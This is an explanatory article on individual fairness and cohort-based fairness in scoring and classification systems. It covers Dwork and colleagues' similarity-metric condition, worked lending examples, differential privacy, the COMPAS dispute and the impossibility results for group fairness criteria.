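# Individual fairness and cohort-based fairness in scoring and classification

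## People, cohorts and outcomes as objects of a fairness test

Banks, employers, courts and advertisers use scoring systems to help decide whom to lend to, interview, release on bail or show an offer. These systems turn what an institution knows about a person into a number or category, which somebody then acts on. Individual fairness and cohort-based fairness are two ways of judging whether such a system treats people fairly. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment. Cohort-based tests sort people into cohorts and measure either how things turn out for each cohort or how its members fare against each other. An evaluator can also ignore both comparisons and ask what finally happened to a particular person and whether she should have got something else. These approaches can give different verdicts on the same system, mostly because they judge different things.

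### Scores, thresholds and classifiers

A score is a number a system gives a person, such as an estimated 0.61 chance of repaying a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates scores that report a present fact from scores that forecast a future one. When a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, the result is either right or wrong at that moment. A forecast is harder to judge for any one person. If ten people get a score of 0.7 for reoffending and seven of them reoffend, the scores match the group's outcome but don't identify the three who would not reoffend.

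*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) splits the decision process into a scoring function, which gives each person a score, and a decision function, which turns that score into a yes or a no. The decision function is usually a threshold, or cutoff, and everyone who scores at or above it gets a yes. For example, schools reduce a set of exam answers to a grade, and then the grade to a pass or fail. Banks reduce years of personal finances to a credit score and lend to people who score above a certain figure.

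A classifier is any rule that assigns people to outcomes, such as a threshold on a score or a rule that sorts people into categories without producing a number. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the paper that set out individual fairness for computer science, uses randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier gives each person a probability for each outcome (say, a 70% chance of seeing the better credit card offer) and then draws the outcome at random. Randomising is useful because probabilities can change gradually from one person to the next, whereas a yes-or-no rule has to jump somewhere unless it gives everyone the same answer.

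Dwork and colleagues define "similar" with a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between two people for a particular task, where 0 means they are alike for that task. Two people may be similar as borrowers but very different as candidates for a nursing job, so lending and hiring need different metrics. Individual fairness then requires that two people's outcome probabilities differ by no more than the distance between them, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition.

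### Three kinds of cohort

Individual fairness has a definition, but "cohort-based fairness" has no settled meaning. It can refer to any test that judges a system by its results across cohorts, or by comparisons made only within one cohort. A cohort is a set of people assessed together, and quite different sets fit that description.

The most familiar cohort is the demographic group, such as the women among the applicants to a university. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, describe group fairness as requiring that different demographic groups get the same treatment "in some average sense". The choice of average is open to argument. Statistical parity requires equal rates of each outcome across the groups, so that if half the applicants are women, half the admitted students are too. Other tests compare the groups' error rates, or check whether people with the same score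 have the predicted outcome equally often in each group (calibration).

A score band is everyone to whom a scoring rule gives the same score or range of scores. Its members may have nothing else in common. Dwork and colleagues take their main example of sorting by rule from a newspaper story. In 2010 The Wall Street Journal's *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* described x+1, a tracking company that could tell from a single click that a visitor to a website was a young parent in Colorado Springs who made about $50,000 a year and often rented children's videos. The company got some details wrong, but Capital One used its guesses to choose which credit cards to show first-time visitors. According to Dwork and colleagues, the tracking network assigned each person to one of 66 groups. The group "White Picket Fences" consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college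 education, whose median household income was just over $50,000.

The 66 groups were market categories rather than numerical scores, so they are score bands only in a loose sense. This made little difference to the visitor, because her category determined which card and terms the bank showed her. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit. A second worry is that two people with almost the same life could land in different categories and see different terms. The remedy in *Fairness Through Awareness* is to assign people to categories at random, with close probabilities for people who are similar under the similarity metric. Capital One could still express its preferences about who should see what, within that limit.

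A fairness test can also consider a selected cohort, the people picked at one stage of a process and then scored alongside one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its top performer. A good engineer has a good chance of promotion on a team of average engineers, but the same engineer has very little chance on a team with a star.

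One person can belong to a demographic group, a score band and a team at once. Suppose a woman applies for a job, screening software puts her in the top tenth of applicants, and the firm hires her onto a team of five. Findings about women applicants, the top tenth and that team are separate, and any one of them could be favorable while the others are unfavorable. The women in the applicant pool are the same people whichever software the firm buys, but different software would put a different set of people in the top tenth, and probably on the team as well. An auditor comparing two systems can therefore follow a demographic group from one to the other, but not a score band.

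### Two applicants and a cutoff

Suppose a lender scores applicants by their estimated chance of repaying and approves everyone who scores 0.60 or above. Two applicants with nearly identical files score 0.61 and 0.59, so only the first gets the loan. The lender has 100 applicants from each of two demographic groups and approves 45 from each.

The lender's decisions separate the two applicants far more than their scores do. Taken at face value, the scores mean that 61 out of 100 people like the first applicant would repay, and 59 out of 100 like the second. If the similarity metric puts the two applicants 0.02 apart, their scores are exactly as far apart as they should be. But the first applicant's chance of approval was 1 and the second's was 0, a gap fifty times the distance between them. The group approval rates don't reflect this gap. They are equal, at 45% each, and would have been the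 same if the lender had switched the two decisions, provided both applicants belong to the same group.

Whether the lender passes a test of individual fairness depends on whether one tests the scores or the decisions. Small and colleagues call this the threshold effect and illustrate it with real credit scores from a 2003 dataset from the credit bureau TransUnion. The decision rule they examine meets a demanding group test, equal error rates for black and white applicants, by giving some applicants a fixed random chance of a loan. Under that rule, a white applicant with a credit score of 25 has a 50% chance of approval, while a white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, although the second is only 1.03 times as likely to default as the first.

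In the made-up case, the lender could close the gap with a lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to his or her score, 0.61 and 0.59. Their chances would then differ by 0.02, which the metric allows. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, the probability that only the first gets a loan is 0.61 × 0.41, about 0.25, and the probability that only the second does is 0.39 × 0.59, about 0.23. Close to half the time, then, one of these two very similar applicants gets a loan and the other does not. A limit on the difference in probabilities does not determine the realised outcome, which is what actually happens to a person.

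The case leaves room for three complaints or inquiries, and they tend to come from different people.

When a rejected loan applicant asks why she was turned down, her question starts from a realised outcome, and the lender's approval rates don't answer it. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a university rejects a student who later graduates with distinction from a comparable university. They ask whether this shows that the first university was unfair or only that it made a mistake. They think the student's claim of unfairness is stronger if she can point to a friend from the same school whom the university admitted with lower grades and test scores.

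A regulator more often asks whether approvals or errors are fairly distributed across cohorts, usually demographic groups. This is partly because, as Dwork and Ilvento note, an outsider can measure group rates without first agreeing on who is similar to whom. Testing for equal rates also resembles the existing American legal concept of disparate impact, which concerns practices that burden one group more than others, whatever their intent. In the lender's case, the regulator sees 45 for each group and has no reason to open either applicant's file.

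Before anybody applies, the designer has to ask whether the rule will treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues frame this as an optimisation problem in which the designer seeks the rule that best serves the lender's purposes among all those that respect the similarity metric. Dwork and Ilvento add that a designer who checks only one component may be checking the wrong thing. A school leaver, for example, may care about whether at least one college admits her with enough financial aid, and a fair admissions rule at any single college does not guarantee that this outcome is fair.

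Any of these people might raise a concern about individual or cohort-based fairness. A regulator might impose the similarity metric for individual fairness, and Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it. A rejected applicant might sue over group rates.

### Like cases, and what a person is due regardless

Individual and cohort comparisons both rest on the old maxim that one should treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* links this maxim to the idea that justice is the opposite of arbitrariness. Someone who applies a stable rule to everyone with the relevant features will treat relevantly similar people the same way.

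Almost everyone in the field accepts the maxim, which suggests that it settles little. Applying it depends on what "relevantly" means. The lender can say that its two applicants differ in the one relevant respect, because only one met the cutoff. The rejected applicant can answer that a difference of 0.02 in a rough estimate is effectively no difference. The maxim is even harder to apply to groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness points out that it could mean that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score. It could also mean that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. These two readings sound equivalent, but they lead to different statistical tests.

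The maxim also leaves open how to treat cases that are not alike. Airport security scans every bag even though passengers pose different risks, and many people think this uniformity is what makes the screening fair.

Some complaints don't depend on whether people are alike. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg divided claims of justice into two kinds. He called a claim non-comparative when "one's due is determined independently of that of other people", and comparative when it depends on how one stands in relation to them. The encyclopedia's entry on justice illustrates the difference with a pie. How big a slice John should have depends on how many others have a claim and what the principle of sharing is. If someone has already promised John the whole pie, one needs to know only about the promise.

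The two kinds of claim can conflict. The same entry gives the example of several scholars who deserve an academic honour about equally, when there are fewer honours than scholars. Honouring only some of them wrongs the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody removes the comparison but gives them all less than they deserve.

The applicant at 0.59 could also make either kind of complaint. "The person at 0.61 got a loan and I didn't" is comparative, and the lender could resolve it by refusing both applicants. "I would have repaid" is non-comparative, so refusing the other applicant wouldn't resolve it and may give that person the same grievance. American constitutional law makes a roughly similar distinction. Courts mostly handle complaints about being treated worse than others under the equal protection clause, and complaints about not being treated as one should be, regardless of how others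 were treated, under the due process clause.

Whether a non-comparative claim is a claim about fairness is disputed. Ben-David and colleagues define fairness as comparative, so a decision about one person, considered alone, can be right or wrong but not unfair. The encyclopedia's survey of algorithmic fairness also includes complaints that a system is inaccurate or that nobody can explain how it works. In one of its examples, a bank's data happen to contain several defaulting borrowers named Jamila. A system trained on those data might mark down the next Jamila, even though she is a good risk, and she could object without knowing how anyone else had fared. The survey treats the choice between "unfair" and "unjust" here as largely a matter of words, but the choice affects what counts as proof. For Ben-David and colleagues, it must always be possible to show a violation of individual fairness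 from a small, fixed number of people and the decisions they got. Under the similarity rule two people are enough, so the files and decisions of the applicants at 0.61 and 0.59 would be sufficient proof. The regulator's question about approval rates can't be settled from a small, fixed number of cases, while the non-comparative complaint can be proved without a second person's file.

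## The case for comparing individuals

Two people's files and the decisions made about them can prove a breach of the similarity rule, but only if someone has already determined how different the two people are and how to measure the difference in their treatment. Dwork and colleagues did both in *Fairness Through Awareness*, posted online in 2011 and presented at a theoretical computer science conference in January 2012. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) still count its underlying principle among the most widely adopted definitions of individual fairness.

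### The condition

Write d(x, y) for the distance that the similarity metric puts between two people, x and y. It is never negative and is the same in both directions. A randomised classifier is then a mapping M from people to outcome probabilities, and Mx is the whole set of probabilities for person x. If x has a 70% chance of approval, Mx puts 0.7 on "approve" and 0.3 on "refuse". One more function, D, measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. The mapping is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

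D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The condition only limits how differently two people may be treated, and never requires different treatment, however far apart they are. A lender that gives everybody the same chance of a loan satisfies it under any metric, because the left side is then 0 for every pair. The distance also has no direction, so if two borrowers are 0.3 apart, a lender can't tell from that which is the better risk. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork called similar treatment for similar people "essential to my notion of fairness" but "clearly not the entire story".

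There are two candidates for D. The simpler is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each outcome. Suppose a bank has three credit cards and shows them to x with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and to y with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.1. This distance is also the largest difference, over all subsets of the cards, between the two people's chances of being shown a card in the subset. Dwork and Ilvento note that with only two outcomes, it is the difference in approval chances.

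The other candidate, D∞, uses the ratio of the larger to the smaller of the two people's probabilities for each outcome. D∞ is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio. If D∞ is at most 0.1, no outcome is more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely for one person as for the other.

Total variation distance and D∞ can differ a lot when an outcome is rare. Suppose a website shows a well-paid job advertisement to one visitor with probability 0.01 and to a similar visitor with probability 0.001. The total variation distance is only 0.009, although the first visitor is ten times as likely to see the advertisement. D∞ is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If the probabilities were 0.509 and 0.5, the total variation distance would again be 0.009, but D∞ would be about 0.018.

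"Fairness Through Awareness" uses both total variation and D∞ because each has advantages. Total variation can never exceed 1, so a designer who uses it has to fit all differences between people onto a scale from 0 to 1. D∞ has no ceiling, so distances well below 1 can mean "similar", and the limit loosens gradually as distances grow. D∞ is also the measure behind differential privacy, the privacy standard from which some of the paper's methods come. For total variation, the paper has an exact theorem about when individual fairness also equalises group rates, but it has no equally exact one for D∞. Since total variation is never larger than D∞, a classifier that passes with D∞ also passes with total variation on the same distances.

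### Who holds the data and who chooses the loss

The framework divides the work between a data owner, which holds the personal information and runs the mapping M, and a vendor, which sees only each person's outcome and acts on it. In the credit card story, the tracking company x+1 was the data owner and Capital One was the vendor. In a talk on the paper, Dwork and colleagues assumed a vendor that is "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable", so they placed the whole fairness requirement on the mapping, which runs before the vendor receives anything.

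The vendor still influences the outcomes by supplying a loss function L(x, a), which gives the vendor's loss if person x gets outcome a. The framework places no restriction on this function, so a vendor could base it on sound actuarial estimates or on prejudice.

The vendor may pursue any goal, so the protection has to come from the metric. A data owner with a secret metric could rate the residents of two neighbourhoods as very different and then treat them as differently as it liked. Dwork and her co-authors wanted the metric to be open to public discussion and refinement. They pointed out that insurers and financial firms already used risk metrics but kept them secret. Dwork described an open metric to Quanta Magazine as a "sunshine" situation, in which people have the right to argue about the metric and influence how it changes. She didn't expect the first attempt to be right. Who should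 settle arguments about the metric remains in dispute.

An outsider can also use a public metric to check a classifier someone else built. The metric may even use information that was unavailable to the classifier. For example, a hospital's triage software might receive only billing codes, while the auditor's metric draws on the full medical record.

### The linear program and three applicants

The data owner's task is a linear program, meaning a problem in which one minimises a weighted sum subject to limits that are themselves weighted sums:

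The optimisation problem is to choose a probability distribution Mx over outcomes for each person x. The chosen distributions minimise the expected loss L(x, a), with a drawn from Mx, averaged over all people. For every pair x and y, the distance between their distributions, D(Mx, My), must be no greater than the distance between the two people, d(x, y).

A solution always exists, because treating everyone identically satisfies every limit. Computers can find the best one in polynomial time, but large populations are still hard to handle because a million people make about 500 billion pairs.

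Three people are enough to show how it works. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants a and b and refuse applicant c. The metric gives d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.3 and d(a, c) = 0.4, so b lies between the other two and much nearer to a. Call the approval chances p_a, p_b and p_c, and measure treatment by total variation. The lender's loss is the chance of refusing a, plus the chance of refusing b, plus the chance of approving c:

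(1 − p_a) + (1 − p_b) + p_c

Without the condition, the lender would choose chances of 1, 1 and 0 and lose nothing. But the chances for b and c would then differ by 1, and the metric allows a difference of at most 0.3.

The loss equals 2 − p_a − (p_b − p_c). Since p_a can't exceed 1 and p_b − p_c can't exceed 0.3, no permitted rule can have a loss below 2 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Approval chances of 1, 0.9 and 0.6 give this loss and stay within all three limits.

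| Rule | Chance for a | Chance for b | Chance for c | Loss | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's first choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A best fair rule | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Another best fair rule | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

A loss of 0.7 is high. The lender could approve everyone without reading their files and lose 1, so its information about the applicants now reduces the loss by only 0.3. With 1,000 applicants of each type, the rule with chances 1, 0.9 and 0.6 would approve about 2,500 people, including about 600 the lender wanted to refuse, and would refuse about 100 it wanted to approve. Without a lottery the loss would be even higher, because no two of these applicants are far enough apart for one to get a definite yes and the other a definite no.

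The whole loss comes from the distance of 0.3 between b and c. If that distance were 0.4, the least possible loss would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. A larger distance between a and b would not reduce it. If the metric had put c at a distance of 1 from both a and b, the lender could have had its first choice with no loss. So the loss depends on how far the lender's view of the applicants departs from the metric. If c is nearly certain to default and b nearly certain to repay, 0.3 is probably the wrong distance, and the lender has a good case for changing it. If the lender's low opinion of c rests on a few noisy data points, 0.7 overstates the actual loss, because some of the loans the lender didn't want to make would have been good ones.

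The last two rows of the table give the lender the same loss, but b and c would both prefer the last one. The linear program minimises only the lender's loss, so it ranks the two rows equally. A solver might return either, and c's chance of a loan could be 0.6 or 0.7 depending on which software the data owner used.

The choice of D matters here too. With the same three distances but D∞ as the measure of difference in treatment, the lender's best rule is to approve everyone. If it refuses c with probability r, it must refuse b with probability at least r/e^0.3, about 0.74r, and a with probability at least r/e^0.4, about 0.67r. It saves r on c and loses at least 1.41r on the other two, so the best r is 0. A designer who wanted to use D∞ would have to increase the distances first.

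Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, studied the same loss for a decision-maker that learns as it makes decisions. For each person in turn, it picks one of two actions and sees only that action's result, much as a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. They proved that the condition creates a zone of randomisation around the line where the better action changes. Inside the zone, some people get the worse action with positive probability, which lowers the reward even if the decision-maker knows everything about the population.

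The fairness condition also makes learning harder. Without it, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. With it, the decision-maker also has to learn how the chances should shift all along the dividing line, which depends on how many people are near each part of it. When each person has four or more features, the shortfall from this extra learning grows faster than the square root. For four features and a million decisions, the growth rates give a shortfall of about 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Xue and colleagues proved that no method can achieve slower growth under the condition, for one common way of measuring distance. The loss is partly offset because a lender that sometimes approves people it would otherwise have refused can see whether they repay, and one of the algorithms from Xue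 and colleagues uses this information.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, propose a relaxation of the pairwise condition. They object that a few difficult pairs can force large changes to a whole model, and that a list of pairs that violate the condition doesn't show which person has been treated oddly. Their score compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of her neighbours' predictions. This can be too forgiving. If a, b and c have approval chances of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a and c count equally as b's neighbours, then the neighbours' average is 0.5 and b gets a perfect score, although her chance is 0.5 away from each of theirs. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that differences can cancel in this way.

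### Why equal rates are not enough

Dwork and her co-authors argued against statistical parity, a cohort test that requires equal rates of each outcome across groups. They saw some value in it, because if both groups see the better card at the same rate, knowing that a person saw it gives no clue to her group. But they thought a vendor could meet the test and still treat particular people very unfairly, and they gave three examples.

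They called the first problem reduced utility. Suppose that people in a minority culture steer the most talented students towards science and engineering and the less talented towards finance, while the majority culture does the reverse. A firm that knows only the majority culture looks for talent among finance students. It can select the same share of each group and still pick the wrong people from the minority. The minority's best students lose out, and so does the firm. A firm aware of both cultures would treat a minority student of mathematics as similar to a majority student of finance. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that the paper's title came from this case.

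In the second example, the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of the minority to build a case against hiring more of them. Suppose it has 100 candidates from each group and interviews 20 from each, choosing the best 20 from the majority and 20 at random from the minority. Both groups have a 20% interview rate, but the strongest minority candidate has only a 20% chance of an interview, while an equally strong majority candidate is certain of one. The minority interviewees will also do worse on average, which the firm can then use to justify not hiring more of them. The same outcome can arise without malice. The paper mentions anecdotal reports of companies whose auditors counted interviews with minority candidates while nobody took much care over which minority candidates were interviewed.

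The third example is subset targeting, in which a vendor shows an advertisement equally often to both groups but chooses minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are very unlikely to. Almost everyone who clicks will then belong to the minority, and the vendor will know it. Similarly, suppose an advertiser wants to find people with AIDS, the law protects people with HIV, and a fifth of the people with HIV have AIDS. The advertiser can show its message to everyone with AIDS, to nobody else with HIV, and to a fifth of the people without HIV. Then 20% of people with HIV and 20% of people without it see the message.

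The examples don't all count equally against cohort tests. A test that compared interview rates among *qualified* candidates would detect the problem in the second example, provided the auditor could tell who was qualified. The third example is a stronger objection, because a test that compares two whole groups can miss what happens to a smaller set of people inside one of them. The first example shows a risk for both approaches. A similarity metric based only on field of study would repeat the firm's mistake, and the individual condition would then require similar treatment for the wrong pairs.

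The first example also rules out the easy remedy of ignoring group membership. Dwork and colleagues called this "fairness through blindness" and thought it failed anyway, because other data can reveal what the classifier ignores. In their talk, they gave the example of a visitor to artofmanliness.com, who has perhaps a 90% chance of being male. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) notes that a blindness rule forbids using a certain attribute, while a similarity metric implicitly defines the only thing a decision may use.

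The paper's appendix, the "Catalog of Evils", lists practices that the condition is meant to prevent. Two are open discrimination and disguised discrimination, in which a classifier relies on browsing history or some other stand-in for membership. Redlining, or denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, is a well-known form of disguised discrimination. Another practice is cutting off a segment of customers in which the minority is over-represented. The condition applies to all of these in the same way because it limits the gap in treatment between two similar people, regardless of which inputs produced the gap or whether anyone intended it.

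The list includes the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism, a trick in which a bank deliberately refuses one good customer from the majority group. When the bank is accused of refusing a minority applicant because of her group, it can then point to this obviously better-qualified applicant whom it also refused. This defence doesn't work under the similarity condition. The bank approved other people very similar to the majority applicant, so his refusal is a second violation.

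A classifier can be unfair without anyone intending it. A talk on the paper gave the example of Google+, a social network that tried to tell real names from fake ones. Most of its training examples were standard American names, so it was likely to make more mistakes with rarer ethnic names. One user complained of being unable to register a real surname of Tungus and Sami origin. Two people with genuine names are alike for the task of detecting fake names, so a large gap between their chances of acceptance would violate the condition.

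All of this protection depends on the metric. If the metric puts residents of two streets 0.9 apart as borrowers, a bank can redline one street and still satisfy the condition. When most of a minority is far from everyone else under the metric, the condition does little to keep the minority's treatment close to everyone else's, so "Fairness Through Awareness" adds a separate scheme for affirmative action.

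### What a vendor can do with an outcome

A fair mapping would be of little use if the vendor could undo it afterwards. The post-processing guarantee rules this out under a certain assumption. If M satisfies the condition, and the vendor chooses its action by applying any function f to a person's outcome, then the actions satisfy the condition too:

D(f(Mx), f(My)) ≤ D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The proof for total variation is short. For any set of actions, person x receives one of them exactly when f maps her outcome into that set. So the difference between two people's chances of receiving one of those actions equals the difference between their chances of getting an outcome that f maps into the set, and the original condition already limits that difference to d(x, y). If the vendor also randomizes, its policy is an average of fixed functions, so the difference under that policy is an average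 of differences that are each at most d(x, y), and it is also at most d(x, y).

For example, suppose the lender in the worked case approves a, b and c with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.6. A vendor then tosses a coin for each approved applicant to decide whether to offer a low interest rate. The probabilities that a, b and c are offered the low rate are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3, so the gaps between them are half the gaps in approval. No other use of the approvals alone could make the gaps larger than they were in approval.

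The guarantee assumes that the vendor applies the same f to everyone and that its action towards a person depends only on that person's own outcome and on coin tosses independent of everyone's data and outcomes. If the vendor also sees an applicant's postcode, it can apply one rule to one street and another rule to the next. The guarantee also fails when a person's result depends on who else the system picked, as with a promotion that goes to the best member of a team. In later work on such processes, Dwork and colleagues note that the original definition was for a system that classifies each person exactly once, independently of all others. If a vendor sees ten independently drawn outcomes for each person, the limit on total variation can rise to ten times d(x, y).

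In the Capital One case, the guarantee could cover which cards the bank showed an anonymous visitor, if the bank knew only her category. It wouldn't cover decisions the bank made after she applied and gave her name, address and income. The bank would then be using its own data about her, so those decisions would need a separate fairness test.

"Post-processing" has two meanings in this literature. Benítez-Peña and colleagues use it for methods that adjust a finished model's predictions to make them fairer. In the guarantee, it means anything a vendor does with a fair outcome, whatever the vendor's motives.

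### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy has the same mathematical form as individual fairness. It limits how much a published analysis can depend on any one person's data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain that every possible output must be "essentially" as likely with a person's record in the database as without it, where a number ε defines "essentially". Individual fairness becomes differential privacy when databases take the place of people and published results take the place of outcomes. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records by which they differ, and D∞ is the distance measure for the results. Two databases that differ by one record are then ε apart, so no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. This is why *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions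 and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, presents individual fairness as a generalisation of differential privacy. The post-processing guarantee also has a direct counterpart in differential privacy, where further calculations on a published result alone cannot weaken its privacy.

Because its fairness condition has the same form as differential privacy, "Fairness Through Awareness" could also borrow the exponential mechanism, which avoids solving the huge linear program. The mechanism maps each person to a random point in the metric space, and the probability of choosing a point falls exponentially with its distance from that person. The paper proves that the average loss stays bounded if people are not too tightly packed and the metric has few effective dimensions. Many metrics on people might meet these conditions, but the distance between databases used in differential privacy does not.

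A private system can still be unfair. In an example from Dwork and Roth, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. Under differential privacy, this does not breach his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Judging whether the higher premium is fair means comparing him with other customers, which requires a metric for how similar people are. Privacy researchers can easily measure how far apart two databases are by counting the records that differ. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that the lack of an equally simple metric for people made fairness "a much harder problem", and she doubted that people could agree on who should be treated similarly. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, individual fairness has been less common in applied work than tests that compare groups because its metric is hard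 to specify.

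## The case for comparing cohorts

Cohort tests need no similarity metric, so an auditor can run them on records of what a system predicted, what then happened, and which group each person belongs to. Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that the auditor also doesn't need to see how the system works, which helps when a company keeps its method secret.

Cohort tests can also find unfairness that is too small to detect by comparing two people. Suppose a lender gives every applicant from one group an approval chance 0.05 lower than that of her closest match in another group. If the metric puts each matched pair 0.05 apart because their job histories differ slightly, no matched pair violates the Lipschitz condition. An auditor who checked one pair would see only two decisions and learn almost nothing about the difference in approval chances. But with 10,000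 applicants in each group and approval rates of 40% and 45%, the disadvantaged group gets 500 fewer loans. That gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

One default cannot show that a repayment score of 0.8 was wrong, but if 400 out of 1,000 borrowers with that score default, the score was too high.

### Four criteria

Researchers call a person positive if she turns out to have the trait a system predicts, such as reoffending, and negative if she doesn't. The system flags her if it predicts that she will be positive. Four criteria account for most of the debate about demographic groups:

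- Statistical parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group.
- Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, the share of people in a score band who turn out positive equals the score.
- Equal false positive rates require that, among people who turn out negative, the system flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false negative rates require that, among people who turn out positive, the system fails to flag the same share of each group.

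The last two together make up equalised odds.

Statistical parity ignores outcomes, so even a perfect predictor fails it when the groups have different base rates. Hedden notes that many researchers reject it as a test of predictions for that reason. Calibration compares outcomes across groups for people with the same score. It appeals because a score of 0.8 should be equally good evidence about anyone who has it. Error rates compare predictions across groups for people with the same outcome, on the view that people who behave alike should be treated alike. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who turned out negative. Dividing by the number flagged instead gives a different figure, and much of the argument about criminal risk scores comes from the difference between the two.

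### How a scoring rule makes its own cohorts

Calibration is assessed within score bands. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) model a scoring rule as a way of sorting people into bins. Each person has a feature vector, which contains all the data the system has about her. The model assumes that the fraction of people with each feature vector who are positive is known. The rule assigns feature vectors to bins and gives each bin a score, which serves as the estimated chance that each person in it is positive. It may split people with the same feature vector between bins at random. It doesn't use group membership, though some feature vectors may be more common in one group than in the other.

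A bin is a score band, so the rule creates the cohorts on which an auditor will check calibration. Take 100 people from one group, of whom 50 have a feature vector with a positive rate of 0.8 and 50 have one with a rate of 0.2. A rule that puts the two halves in separate bins with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 is calibrated. So is a rule that puts everyone in a single bin with a score of 0.5, since half of the 100 are positive. A third rule could start with the two separate bins, swap ten randomly chosen people from each, and change the scores to 0.68 and 0.32, and it would also be calibrated. Checking calibration therefore can't show which rule is better, even though a person in the 0.2 half could get a score of 0.2, 0.32, 0.5 or 0.68 depending on the rule and the swap.

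A vendor may pass a test of calibration by group without doing anything special. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training with no fairness requirement already produces this calibration in many settings. Passing may therefore show little more than competent training, although failing would still be informative.

### The COMPAS dispute

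In 2016 the choice between calibration and error rates became a public controversy over COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American bail, sentencing and parole decisions. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, criminal behaviour among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality, but not race.

ProPublica, a news organisation, called the risk-scoring tool COMPAS biased against black people after comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica acknowledged that the tool made mistakes about both groups "at roughly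 the same rate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but it more often overstated the risk of black defendants and understated the risk of white defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Flores and two colleagues added that at each score, roughly the same percentage of black and white defendants reoffended. ProPublica's critics were right about calibration, in the weaker sense that a score corresponded to the same risk in both groups, and ProPublica was right about error rates.

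Neither side could observe crime directly, so "reoffending" in these data means a new arrest within two years. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some people in that group who were counted as correct predictions would have been counted as false positives had they belonged to the other. Equal reoffending rates at each score don't rule this out, because those rates are calculated from the same arrests.

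### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict extends beyond COMPAS. Their theorem concerns three requirements. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, is that positive people have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, is that negative people do too. They treat the two balance requirements as general versions of equal false negative and false positive rates.

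A short calculation shows why all three can rarely hold. In a calibrated band, the scores add up to the expected number of positives, so a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of positive people and y the average score of negative people, and suppose that both are the same in groups A and B. Then in each group

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p.

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

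(p_A − p_B)(x − y) = p_A − p_B.

If the base rates differ, x − y must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive person must have a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A second theorem shows that a rule can almost meet all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Both results apply to human judges and software. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. She replaced calibration with a condition on the share of flagged people who turn out positive.

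Suppose a system scores 100 people from each of two groups, puts each person in a band of 0.8 or 0.2, and flags everyone in the 0.8 band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band (0.8) | 50 people: 40 positive, 10 negative | 20 people: 16 positive, 4 negative |
| Low band (0.2) | 50 people: 10 positive, 40 negative | 80 people: 16 positive, 64 negative |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
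| Flagged people who turn out positive | 80% | 80% |
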